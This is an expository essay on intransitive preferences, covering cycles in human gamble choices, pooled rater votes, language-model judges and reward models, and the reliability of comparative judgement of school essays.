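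The best evidence for individual cycles comes from gambles of another kind, which Pogrebna and Butler (2018), in *Predictably Intransitive Preferences*, introduced. Each has three equally likely prizes, for example:

- X pays 15, 15 or 3.
- Y pays 10 whatever happens.
- Z pays 27, 5 or 5.

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who follows the simple rule of always picking the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle, taking X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

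In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave four such sets to students, who judged every pair twice in each of 30 short sessions. Birnbaum excluded two students who answered almost at random and found significant evidence that 7 of the remaining 22 had intransitive preferences at least part of the time. About 95% of the time, one student seems to have held the cyclic preferences that this rule produces. Another began with mostly transitive choices and then, in the last eight sessions, followed the cycle on all 64 possible occasions. That student's choice rates, averaged over the whole experiment, still satisfy the mixture condition for all four sets.

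There are some reasons for caution. The students did all 30 sessions online within two hours. Five students chose the worse gamble more than half the time on Birnbaum's two check questions, in which one gamble never paid less than the other and sometimes paid more. The true-and-error model also failed its test of fit for three students, including the one who switched, but an unbroken run of 64 cycles is convincing even without a model.

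### Cycles in pooled votes

Reward data usually pool the choices of many raters, so differences between raters can have the same effect as differences between the professor's days. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. The pooled votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one. Every rater's ranking is transitive, so a cycle in pooled votes doesn't show that any rater is intransitive.

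But no single score per answer can reproduce those votes. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split, but the raters split 67 to 33. The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.08, while the Bradley-Terry model requires them to sum to zero. A reward model that learned these scores would not steer the language model toward any of the three answers, although every rater had a clear favourite.

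Raters whose individual choices are intransitive could produce nearly the same votes, as in Birnbaum's example of 66 cycles one way and 34 the other. If the cycle comes from groups with different rankings, a developer could train a separate score for each group, but if individual raters choose in cycles, even a separate score for each rater would fail.

To find out which is happening, the developer needs identified raters who each judge all three pairs, preferably twice in one session. Judging each pair twice takes six judgments per rater, or 600 per prompt for a hundred raters. The developer can then use the true-and-error model to estimate the share of intransitive raters from a single such session. Memory is a bigger problem here than with gambles, because a rater who recognises two answers may repeat the earlier verdict, which makes errors look rarer than they are. Placing unrelated comparisons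 between the repeats would help.

The choice of answers matters too. Tversky thought that researchers were unlikely to detect consistent cycles unless a theory guided the choice of items, and recommended many repetitions of a few well-chosen items. For reward data, one could write three answers that rank differently on accuracy, clarity and tone:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
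| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
| C | middle | worst | best |

A rater who prefers whichever answer is better on more of the three qualities will choose B over A, C over B and A over C. Guidelines that tell raters to count criteria this way could therefore create cycles in the choices of raters who would otherwise have none.

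## Language models as judges: testing for cycles beyond chance

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it cannot produce a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A scores higher than C, however badly the model learned from its raters. An auditor will therefore find no cycles in a reward model's scores, even if the raters' choices were not transitive.

Searching for cycles makes sense for the choices that a reward model learns from, provided that raters compared every pair in a set of at least three answers to the same prompt. It also makes sense for a model judge, which is a language model that reads two answers and picks the better one. Developers use model judges to rank language models and to produce training preferences without human raters. A model judge handles each pair separately, so it can pick A over B, B over C and C over A.

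### Counting circular triads

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the standard count in 1940. It applies to a judge who has compared every pair of n items once, without ties. Any three items form a triad. In a consistent triad one item beats both of the others, and in a circular triad none does. An item with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triads. Adding these up over all the items gives the number of consistent triads, and the remaining triads are circular:

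circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s(s − 1)/2

For n items, the largest possible number of circular triads is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 minus the ratio of the observed number to this maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose a judge compares five answers in all ten pairs, and the answers win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 times. Of the ten triads, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 are consistent and two are circular. Five items allow at most five circular triads, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A coin-flipping judge makes a quarter of all triads circular on average, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are cycles. With five items, this gives an average coefficient of 0.5, so 0.6 is hardly better than guessing. With 30 items the average is only 0.09, so coefficients from sets of different sizes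 are not comparable.

Small sets also make poor tests. A judge choosing at random produces no cycles 12% of the time with five answers and 2% of the time with six. A judge therefore has to compare at least six answers, in all 15 pairs, before the absence of cycles is significant at the 5% level. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) provides confidence intervals for the coefficient. Ties need a different count because they create new kinds of inconsistent triad. Without ties, at most two of the four triads among four items can be circular, but *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows that all four can be inconsistent when ties are allowed.

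A judge can do much better than chance and still not fit a single scale. Even a judge that fits one perfectly will produce some cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 77.8%, as Bradley-Terry requires, 18.7% of single rounds of the three comparisons will form a cycle, split equally between the two directions. To test the scale, an auditor has to compare the number of cycles with the number the fitted scores imply, or repeat the comparisons and check whether cycles run more often in one direction. In simulations by Singh and Davidov, a version of the triad count often missed a lack of fit that their own test detected, because it examines triads one at a time instead of combining the evidence from all the comparisons.

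### What a cycle rate is a percentage of

Researchers usually report a single percentage of "intransitive" judgments, but they count different things. The rate that coin-flipping would produce depends on the definition:

| What counts as a violation | Percentage of | Coin-flipping judge |
|---|---|---|
| A cycle in either direction | all triads | 25% |
| Only A over B, B over C, C over A | all triads | 12.5% |
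| A cycle in either direction | triads in which B wins once and loses once | 50% |
| At least one cycle | prompts with four answers | 62.5% |

Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested three model judges on long answers to complex questions. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Their illustration of the method indicates that these are not percentages of all triads. If B beats both A and C, the comparison of A with C cannot complete a cycle, and they set the triad aside as untestable. The same reasoning applies if B loses to both. With both groups removed, coin-flipping gives 50%. (If they removed only the triads in which B wins twice, it gives 33%.)

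This selection makes the rates look higher. B is the middle answer in only a third of consistent triads, so the other two-thirds are excluded, while every circular triad is kept. If the labels A, B and C are unrelated to quality, the three rates correspond to 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads. Gemini 2.5's rate is then less than a quarter of the 25% expected from coin-flipping, whereas 15.3%, if misread as a percentage of all triads, would be more than half. Jahan and colleagues don't report how many triads they tested, so the difference between 12.2% and 15.3% may be due to chance.

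The order in which the judge sees the answers can matter even more. If a judge always picks the first answer, every triad is circular when the pairs appear as A–B, B–C and C–A, as in Jahan and colleagues' illustration, but none is when the last pair appears as A–C. Randomising the order within each pair makes the same judge's choices random.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging. They had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare three language models' answers to the instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark. They reported cycles as a percentage of all instructions, so guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% to 8% of instructions, depending on which three models it compared. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23%, close to the chance rate. Swapping the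 order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions.

GPT-4-Turbo's rate of cycles was highest when the three models were about equally good. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close, the judge may apply different criteria to different pairs, as in rock-paper-scissors. But the Bradley-Terry model also predicts more cycles among close items, so the pattern alone doesn't establish this. Some cycles remained even where all three preferences stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased the number of cycles.

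For one other published result, the baseline is unclear. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found intransitivity in 10.8% of samples for a small Llama 3 judge and 7.6% for a large one. They counted cases in which the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. If a sample is any triad with fixed labels, coin-flipping gives 12.5% and the small judge did little better. If they first selected the triads that meet the first two conditions, coin-flipping gives 50% and both judges did well. (All the judges in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current models.)

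### Consistent judges can be wrong or unstable

In Jahan and colleagues' study, the highest violation rate among the three judges was three times the lowest, yet each judge agreed with human preferences 68% or 69% of the time. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

Consistency within one run also doesn't guarantee the same ranking in the next. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a method that draws a random ranking for each run and answers every comparison from it. The method produces no cycles, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. They tested three small open models on two real tasks, ranking homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama was the most consistent within a run on all four datasets. Qwen was the least consistent within a run on three of them, but its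 rankings were the most stable from run to run on all four.

Pokharel and colleagues also report that the percentage of circular triads stayed flat as the number of items grew, whereas a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores predicts a steep fall. This is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry than it seems. They drew the smaller sets at random from the full set, and the average rate in random subsets must match the rate in the full set for any judge. The predicted fall also depends on each new item extending the scale, so that most items are far apart. Adding households from the same population would mostly fill in the existing scale.

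Auditors can estimate the cycle rate without having the judge compare every pair. If the judge compares a random 40% of the pairs, only 6.4% of triads have all three comparisons, but the cycle rate among those triads is an unbiased estimate of the overall rate. With 500 patients, that is still about 1.3 million triads.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

AlpacaEval ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. If a single scale fitted the judge's choices, any baseline would give the same order, apart from sampling error. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings by using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions.

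The averaged win rates contained no cycles, so the disagreements came from smaller departures from a perfect scale. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split evenly against each other, but GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it only 68% of the time. Agreement on exact positions is also a strict measure, since one model that moves up three places displaces three others. Even on a perfect scale, some closely matched models would change places by chance, because each win rate is an average over a limited number of instructions.

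Xu and colleagues attribute the dependence on the baseline to the judge's intransitive choices on individual instructions, but a judge whose choices are transitive on every instruction could produce it too. Suppose the judge's ranking of three models, A, B and C, changes from instruction to instruction as the professor's ranking of places changed from day to day. With C as the baseline, B wins 67% of the time and A wins 33%, so B ranks above A, although A beats B in 67% of direct comparisons.

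As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 82.1% to 86.3%. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the improvement means that four more pairs are in the same order as in Arena's ranking. They also describe a scheme that needs fewer comparisons because it matches a new model only against opponents of similar strength, and it gives nearly the same results.

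### One ordering or several

If a model judge's choices don't fit one scale, they might still fit a mixture of several. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight language models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. In four tasks of 50 items each, the models compared two items at a time and chose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car scenario, the American city with more inhabitants, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged all 1,225 pairs in each task in both orders and under four wordings, several times each, with random letters as labels.

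Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They ordered the items in each triad by average win rate. If the top item beat the middle one 70% of the time and the middle beat the bottom 60%, the condition required the top to beat the bottom at least 70% of the time. If it did so only 65% of the time, the shortfall was five points. They averaged the shortfalls over all triads, counting zero where the condition held.

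Chance produces some shortfall even when the condition holds exactly, so they simulated how much to expect. They fitted a curve that could take any shape as long as the win rate only rose with the gap between two items' average win rates. From this curve they generated 1,000 artificial datasets, each with as many comparisons as the real one. The real shortfall was nearly always significantly larger. To rule out effects of wording and order, they repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order, and the shortfall remained significant every time.

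The size of the excess varied widely. The typical excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the car dilemmas, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, which is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Chawla and colleagues conclude from these results that no single ordering can explain the choices. This conclusion depends on their assumption about noise. They write that all random utility models, in which a choice depends on each item's score plus random noise, satisfy strong transitivity. That is true if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item, which is how they define the family. But Thurstone's general model allows the noise to vary more for some items than for others, and the earlier example with one unpredictable item fell nine points short of strong transitivity even though it had a single fixed ordering. Correlated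 noise can have the same effect, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Their own mixture is also a random utility model in the broad sense, since its scores vary together from one choice to the next.

A majority cycle is harder to reconcile with a single ordering. GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete. Bell-shaped noise can't produce this cycle, even if its spread differs between options. Noise with a sufficiently odd shape can, as with the gambles that beat one another in a circle, but that seems a strained explanation of a language model's choices. However, this is one of 19,600 triads, and the average shortfall doesn't show how many others are real majority cycles. Counting the majority cycles and comparing that count with its own simulated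 baseline would give better evidence against a single ordering.

Their simulated baseline is also approximate. Average win rates bunch near 0 and 100%, so the same gap in win rates can correspond to different gaps in score. Running the test on data simulated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model would show whether the test rejects a single scale more than 5% of the time when the data do follow one.

#### What the mixture found

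The mixture model contains up to five lists of Bradley-Terry scores. For each comparison, it picks one list at random, with fixed weights, and then either follows that list's scores or chooses either option with equal probability. Chawla and colleagues summarise the weights as an effective number of orderings. Two equally weighted lists count as 2. For human choices on the car dilemmas, they found weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, which count as about 2.6.

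| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

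The asterisks mark four fits in which the estimation procedure did not converge properly, so those numbers are unreliable. Values close to 5 also need caution, because 5 is the maximum the model allows. In tests on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well and did worse with five.

In nine of the 28 cases, the mixture reduced to essentially one ordering, although the earlier test had found significant violations of strong transitivity in all nine. For example, OLMo 3 on half-lives had a typical excess of 7.7 points and an effective count of 1.00. A single list of scores with some coin-flipping satisfies strong transitivity, so something other than the mixture must explain these violations, such as unequal spreads or similarity between items.

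The factual tasks also make it less clear that several orderings reflect several sets of values. Cities have only one correct order of population, but four of the seven models needed two or more lists. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest city, third in two of its lists and forty-first in the one with the most weight. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", but the pattern could equally come from one ordering in which Denver has a wide spread because the model's estimate of its size is uncertain. A wide spread would also lead to more violations of strong transitivity, which occurred in 13.8% of triads that include Denver, compared with 5.7% overall.

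The mixture predicted choice rates on held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry scale in most cases. The improvement was largest on the car dilemmas and half-lives, with little or none on jokes and populations. This is good evidence that one Bradley-Terry scale is often inadequate, but Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with a preference tree or a model with unequal spreads.

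Choice rates alone also can't distinguish the mixture from true cycles, which was Birnbaum's objection to similar tests on people. Each comparison is a separate call to the language model, and under the mixture each call uses a newly drawn ordering, so the data contain no sessions in which one ordering should persist. An experimenter could create such sessions by asking about all three pairs in a single conversation and repeating it many times. If the language model uses one ordering per conversation, no conversation should contain a cycle. But the earlier answers would be in the model's context, and that alone might make its later answers agree with them.

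### Preference models that can represent cycles

If cycles are real, a developer can remove them from the data, as *ELSPR* (2025) proposes for training model judges, or use a preference model that can represent them. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) give theoretical support for the second option in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also prove that with at least three raters, each with a consistent ranking, at least one majority cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

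The second result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater builds a ranking by picking answers one at a time, and that each remaining answer's chance of being picked is proportional to its fixed strength. Under that assumption, the chance that a random rater prefers A to B follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so one score per answer fits the population perfectly. The cycles arise because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. Three raters with random rankings produce a majority cycle in 5.6% of triads, or about seven of the 120 triads that ten answers form. An auditor who pools the votes of a few consistent raters should therefore expect some cycles, but in fewer than the 25% of triads that would be circular if coin flips decided each comparison.

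The General Preference Model represents cycles by giving each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score. In its simplest form, each answer is a point on a circle, and

log-odds of A beating B = c × sin(angle from A to B)

Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart then beat one another in a loop. When c is 0.8, each beats the next by two to one. But no fourth answer on the circle can beat all three, because it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each.

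In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this limit and show that adding more dimensions only partly removes it. Their hybrid adds an ordinary score difference to the circular term, so an answer with a high enough score can beat every answer in a cycle. They tested it on artificial preferences in which one answer beat three others that formed a cycle. The hybrid learned both parts, faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model with four dimensions. With two dimensions, the General Preference Model could not learn the cycle.

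On real benchmarks the gains are small. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick valid answers out of a set. Huang and colleagues trained each type of preference model from two language models and report these average scores:

| Preference model | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General Preference Model, best version | 56.4 | 70.1 |
| Hybrid, best version | 57.6 | 71.0 |

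Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results in the "Ties" category, where several answers are equally correct. On Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51 and Bradley-Terry scored 73.53. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so the two differ by a single item. With categories this small, chance could move the overall average by about a point. Removing one of the hybrid's components sometimes raised its score, which also suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise.

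Even a larger gain would not show that the hybrid had captured real cycles, because a model can pick valid answers without representing cycles. The circular term can also learn part of the ordinary ranking. In theory, it represents cycles alone if the answers' points average to zero, but Huang and colleagues found that they did not.

The hybrid did better when Huang and colleagues used it to train language models. Gemma 2 9B reached a length-controlled win rate of 52.2% on AlpacaEval with the hybrid and 48.8% with Bradley-Terry. Part of the difference may come from the training method, which they changed at the same time. In a similar experiment with the smaller preference model, the new method accounted for 1.75 points. The evaluation also relies on a model judge and a fixed baseline, the arrangement that Xu and colleagues found unreliable for ranking models.

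A more direct test would use real prompts with three answers each and repeated judgments of every pair. A developer would train the hybrid and Bradley-Terry models on two of the three pairs for some prompts and all three for others, then compare their predictions for the omitted pairs. If the hybrid predicted them no better, its ability to represent cycles would be of little use on such data.

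## School essays: finding raters who do not fit, and measuring reliability

Choices can also fail to fit a single scale because a few raters judge quality differently from the rest. Researchers who assess schoolwork routinely look for such raters. In comparative judgement, which Alastair Pollitt proposed in 2004 as an alternative to marking, teachers read two pieces of student work at a time and pick the better one. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their choices gives each piece a score. A strict teacher and a lenient one may give the same two essays very different marks but still agree on which is better.

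Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried this on 564 essays from an English geography exam about whether "soft" engineering manages river floods better than "hard" engineering. The essays form 158,766 possible pairs, but the 23 teachers and examiners made only 3,519 comparisons, about 153 each. Each essay appeared in about twelve comparisons. The scores had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error.

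### The misfit statistic

To find raters who disagreed with the rest, Whitehouse and Pollitt compared each rater's choices with those that the common scores predict. For each comparison, let p be the predicted probability that the first item wins, and let x be 1 if the rater chose that item and 0 otherwise. Then

misfit = Σ(x − p)² / Σp(1 − p)

The denominator is the numerator's expected value for a rater whose choices follow the predicted probabilities, so such a rater should get a value near 1.

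Suppose a rater makes four comparisons in which the first item's predicted chance of being chosen is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the rater chooses the first item in all but the third. The squared differences between the choices (1 if the first item is chosen, 0 if not) and the predicted chances are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, which add up to 0.70. Their expected values are 0.09, 0.16, 0.21 and 0.24, which also add up to 0.70, so the misfit, the ratio of the two totals, is 1.00. If the rater had also rejected the first item in the 0.9 comparison, the first squared difference would have been 0.81, the total 1.50 and the misfit about 2.1.

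Four comparisons are too few to judge a rater. A rater who followed the predicted probabilities exactly would still reach 2.1 or more about 7% of the time. The number of comparisons needed depends on how lopsided the pairs are. The table below shows how many are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rater who chooses by coin flip, using a test that wrongly flags 5% of good raters.

| Favourite's predicted chance | Coin-flipper's average misfit | Comparisons needed |
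|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.13 | about 15 |
| 67% | 1.25 | about 50 |
| 60% | 1.08 | about 150 |
| 50% | 1.00 | no number is enough |

In an even pair, (x − 0.5)² is 0.25 whichever item the rater picks, so the misfit is always 1. The statistic can pick out a minority, but it cannot detect two opposed camps of equal size. If half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the fitted scores are equal, the predicted chance of either choice is 50%, and no rater shows up as a misfit.

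### Why raters misfit

The average misfit in the geography study was 0.78. Whitehouse and Pollitt note that the values depend partly on how the software treats essays that won or lost every comparison, and they set their cutoffs relative to the other raters. One rater was more than two standard deviations above the average, and three more were at least one above. But in any bell-shaped distribution, about four of 23 raters will be more than one standard deviation above the average, even if all of them are good. To avoid flagging good raters, an auditor could simulate choices from the fitted scores for each rater's own set of pairs, and flag only raters whose misfit exceeds nearly all of the simulated values.

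A rater can misfit because of carelessness, a different criterion, or chance. Chance is unlikely to explain a large misfit after 150 comparisons, when a good rater's misfit typically varies by less than 0.1. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the geography results either, since raters with high misfit tended to take longer over each comparison (a correlation of 0.60). Whitehouse and Pollitt suggest that slow raters may have been looking for things that the essays didn't contain.

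They also found that teachers who taught only younger students, at GCSE level, had an average misfit of 1.19, compared with 0.67 for those who taught only at the level of the exam. But just two of the 23 raters taught only younger students, so this is weak evidence about who makes a good rater.

Looking at the surprising choices would help to separate the causes. If a rater is careless, they should be scattered at random. If a rater gives extra credit for case studies, they should occur mostly in pairs where one essay has more case studies than the other.

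The distinction matters when deciding whether to remove a rater. Suppose eight of ten teachers prefer a clear essay to a well-researched one 90% of the time, and the other two prefer the well-researched essay 90% of the time. The pooled rate is 74% for the clear essay. The eight have a misfit of about 0.6 and the two about 2.6. Removing the two raises the clear essay's rate to 90% and more than doubles its lead, from 1.05 to 2.20. The remaining teachers agree more with one another, but the scores no longer reflect the views of the two who valued research more.

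Whitehouse and Pollitt describe a study by Bramley and Gill in which researchers could drop up to four of seven raters and the software could still place the work on a single scale. That limit depended partly on how much the raters' sets of work overlapped, so it is a poor guide to how many raters it is reasonable to drop.

### Two measures of reliability

The 0.97 in the geography study is a scale separation reliability, which estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between items:

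reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

The essays' scores had a standard deviation of 4.96 and a typical standard error of 0.81, so the reliability was (24.6 − 0.66)/24.6 = 0.97. Reliability depends on the spread of the items as well as on the raters. With the same standard error and a standard deviation of 1.5, it would be 0.71. A set of similar answers to one prompt could therefore have low reliability even if the raters were careful.

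The standard errors assume that every choice is an independent draw from the Bradley-Terry model. If raters have lasting differences in taste, a second group's scores will differ from the first's by more than the standard errors imply. A more direct way to measure reliability is to fit scores separately to the choices of two independent groups and correlate the two sets of scores. Researchers with only one group can split it in half at random many times and take the typical correlation between the halves' scores.

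Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, calculated separation reliability and split-half correlation for 101 sets of comparisons. The medians were 0.91 and 0.79 respectively. Much of that gap arises because each half has only half the data, and a standard correction for this raises 0.79 to 0.88. The gap can be far larger in individual datasets. One with nine novice raters had a separation reliability of 0.76 and a split-half correlation of 0.26.

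An earlier analysis of 26 groups of raters was more favourable to the separation coefficient. In *Scale Separation Reliability*, Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017) concluded that it is a good estimate of the agreement between groups. But their standard was lenient, since the range of error they accepted allowed the coefficient to exceed the split-half correlation by as much as 0.4.

Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes a worrying case from the International Baccalaureate in which two groups of raters judged the same essays. The separation reliability was 0.95, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.64. If 95% of the variation in each set had been real differences on the same scale, the correlation would have been about 0.95. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and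 0.87, much closer to the separation reliabilities of about 0.9.

These two measures, like tests of fit, cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, so finding one requires outside evidence. In the geography study, the scores correlated at 0.63 with the marks that examiners had given the same essays. The marks were unreliable, since two markers' results on a similar question correlated at only 0.59. But if the marks and the scores measured the same quality, with reliabilities of 0.59 and 0.97, they should have correlated at about 0.76. Either the two methods rewarded somewhat different things, or 0.97 overstated the scores' reliability.

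### High reliability from random choices

The geography study's reliability was probably too high because the study used adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to match essays of similar quality. This avoids wasting raters' time on obvious comparisons. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated the method in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* and found that it can substantially inflate the separation reliability, producing values above 0.8 even from random data.

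Suppose, for example, that all the essays are equally good and the raters choose by flipping a coin. Under random pairing, an essay that wins its first three comparisons by luck then meets average opponents. It wins about half of those comparisons, and its score falls back towards the average. Under adaptive pairing, its next opponents are other lucky winners with high scores. It still wins about half the time, but because its opponents have high scores, its own score stays high.

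The standard errors may not reveal the problem. If the software calculates them as though the opponents' scores were known, twelve comparisons with evenly matched opponents give a standard error of about 0.58. Scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 would then give a calculated reliability of 0.8, even if all of that variation were due to luck.

In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) looked for the same inflation in real judgments of English essays. In the final journal version, adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.97. To see how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale, they had raters compare every possible pair in a subset of the essays. Correcting for the stretch lowered the reliability to 0.84. A separate study with non-adaptive pairing gave a reliability of 0.72, yet its scores agreed slightly better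 with the principal examiner's marks.

Kinnear and colleagues found a similar pattern across studies. The 19 adaptive datasets had an average separation reliability of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for non-adaptive datasets with a similar range of comparisons per item. The geography scores also look stretched. The best and worst essays' scores differed by 23.2, which implies odds of about 12 billion to one that the best would beat the worst.

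#### The defenders' reply

Kimbell, whose project at Goldsmiths, University of London, developed the adaptive method, accepts that the original software inflated reliability. He recounts how Rangel-Smith and Lynch investigated the problem for Digital Assess, the company that ran the software. In their simulations, reliability was inflated most in the first ten rounds and when raters were inconsistent. (In each round, every item is compared at least once.) The original software aimed to pair items with scores 0.67 apart. Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended a gap of at least 1.5 with at least 15 rounds, or a gap of 2.5 with at least 12.

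Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation. But he asked whether adaptive pairing was still worthwhile, since random pairing gives a trustworthy result with somewhat more judging.

The benefit of comparing items of similar quality, rather than random pairs, depends on how widely the items differ in quality. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item beats the other, so it is largest when the two are evenly matched. Bramley considers a standard deviation of 1.9 realistic. With that spread, a random pair supplies 0.125 on average and a pair 1.5 apart supplies 0.149, about a fifth more. With a standard deviation of 6.6, the figure that Rangel-Smith and Lynch associate with expert raters, the pair 1.5 apart would supply more than three times as much as a random one. Past adaptive studies can't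 settle which spread is realistic, because adaptive pairing inflates the estimated spread.

The companies have drawn different conclusions. RM Education, which acquired the software, adopted the wider gap, according to Kimbell, and reassures its customers about the issue in RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. The paper argues that adaptive pairing can greatly increase the bias in the scores themselves, and that current statistical corrections don't remove it.

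### Checking the raters behind a reward model

The misfit statistic suits reward data well because it doesn't require two people to judge the same pair. The reward model gives a predicted probability for every comparison, so a rater's comparisons can come from any mixture of prompts. An auditor needs to know which rater made each choice and to have enough choices from each rater. MultiPref averages about 184 judgments per rater, which is enough for most purposes.

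The auditor should use comparisons held out from training, as in a calibration check. It also helps to compare raters who worked on similar prompts, because a reward model that is overconfident about medical questions will produce high misfit for everyone who judged them.

Without such a check, developers often rely on a rater's general record. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses 13,952 comparisons that Gienapp and colleagues collected from crowdworkers, covering 1,271 arguments. Only one worker judged each pair, so the paper reports no figure for agreement between raters. For quality control, Gienapp and colleagues required workers to have an approval rate of at least 95% on the crowdsourcing site. But each argument appears in about 22 comparisons, so anyone who knew which worker made each choice could calculate a misfit value for each worker who made enough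 choices.

#### Weighting raters

Instead of removing raters, a developer can estimate how much weight each one deserves. Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that a rater makes a real judgment with probability q and otherwise guesses:

P(rater chooses A over B) = q × (Bradley-Terry probability) + (1 − q)/2

Christiano and colleagues made a similar allowance for random answers, but fixed it at 10% for everyone. Here the software estimates q for each rater together with the items' scores. For each choice, it calculates the probability that the rater was really judging, and uses this as the choice's weight. Suppose a rater has a q of 0.8. If the rater chooses an item with a 90% Bradley-Terry probability of winning, the choice gets a weight of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 0.88. If the rater chooses its opponent, the weight is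 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 0.44, about half as much.

Aczel and colleagues tested the method by resampling the raters in each dataset thousands of times and checking how often it still identified the best item. (Two of them worked for Mabyduck, a company that sells this kind of evaluation.)

| Dataset | Plain Bradley-Terry | With rater quality |
|---|---|---|
| HUMAINE (language models) | 97.4% | 98.5% |
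| MT-Bench (language models) | 100% | 100% |
| Image compression, screened raters | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| Image compression, unscreened raters | 23.6% | 61.4% |

The gain was small on language models, and on HUMAINE the whole ranking's agreement with the public leaderboard hardly changed. The large gain came from image raters who had not passed checks of their eyesight and screens. With raters who had passed, the plain model did nearly as well as the weighted one. Unlike any method based on agreement, such checks don't penalise a rater for having unusual taste.

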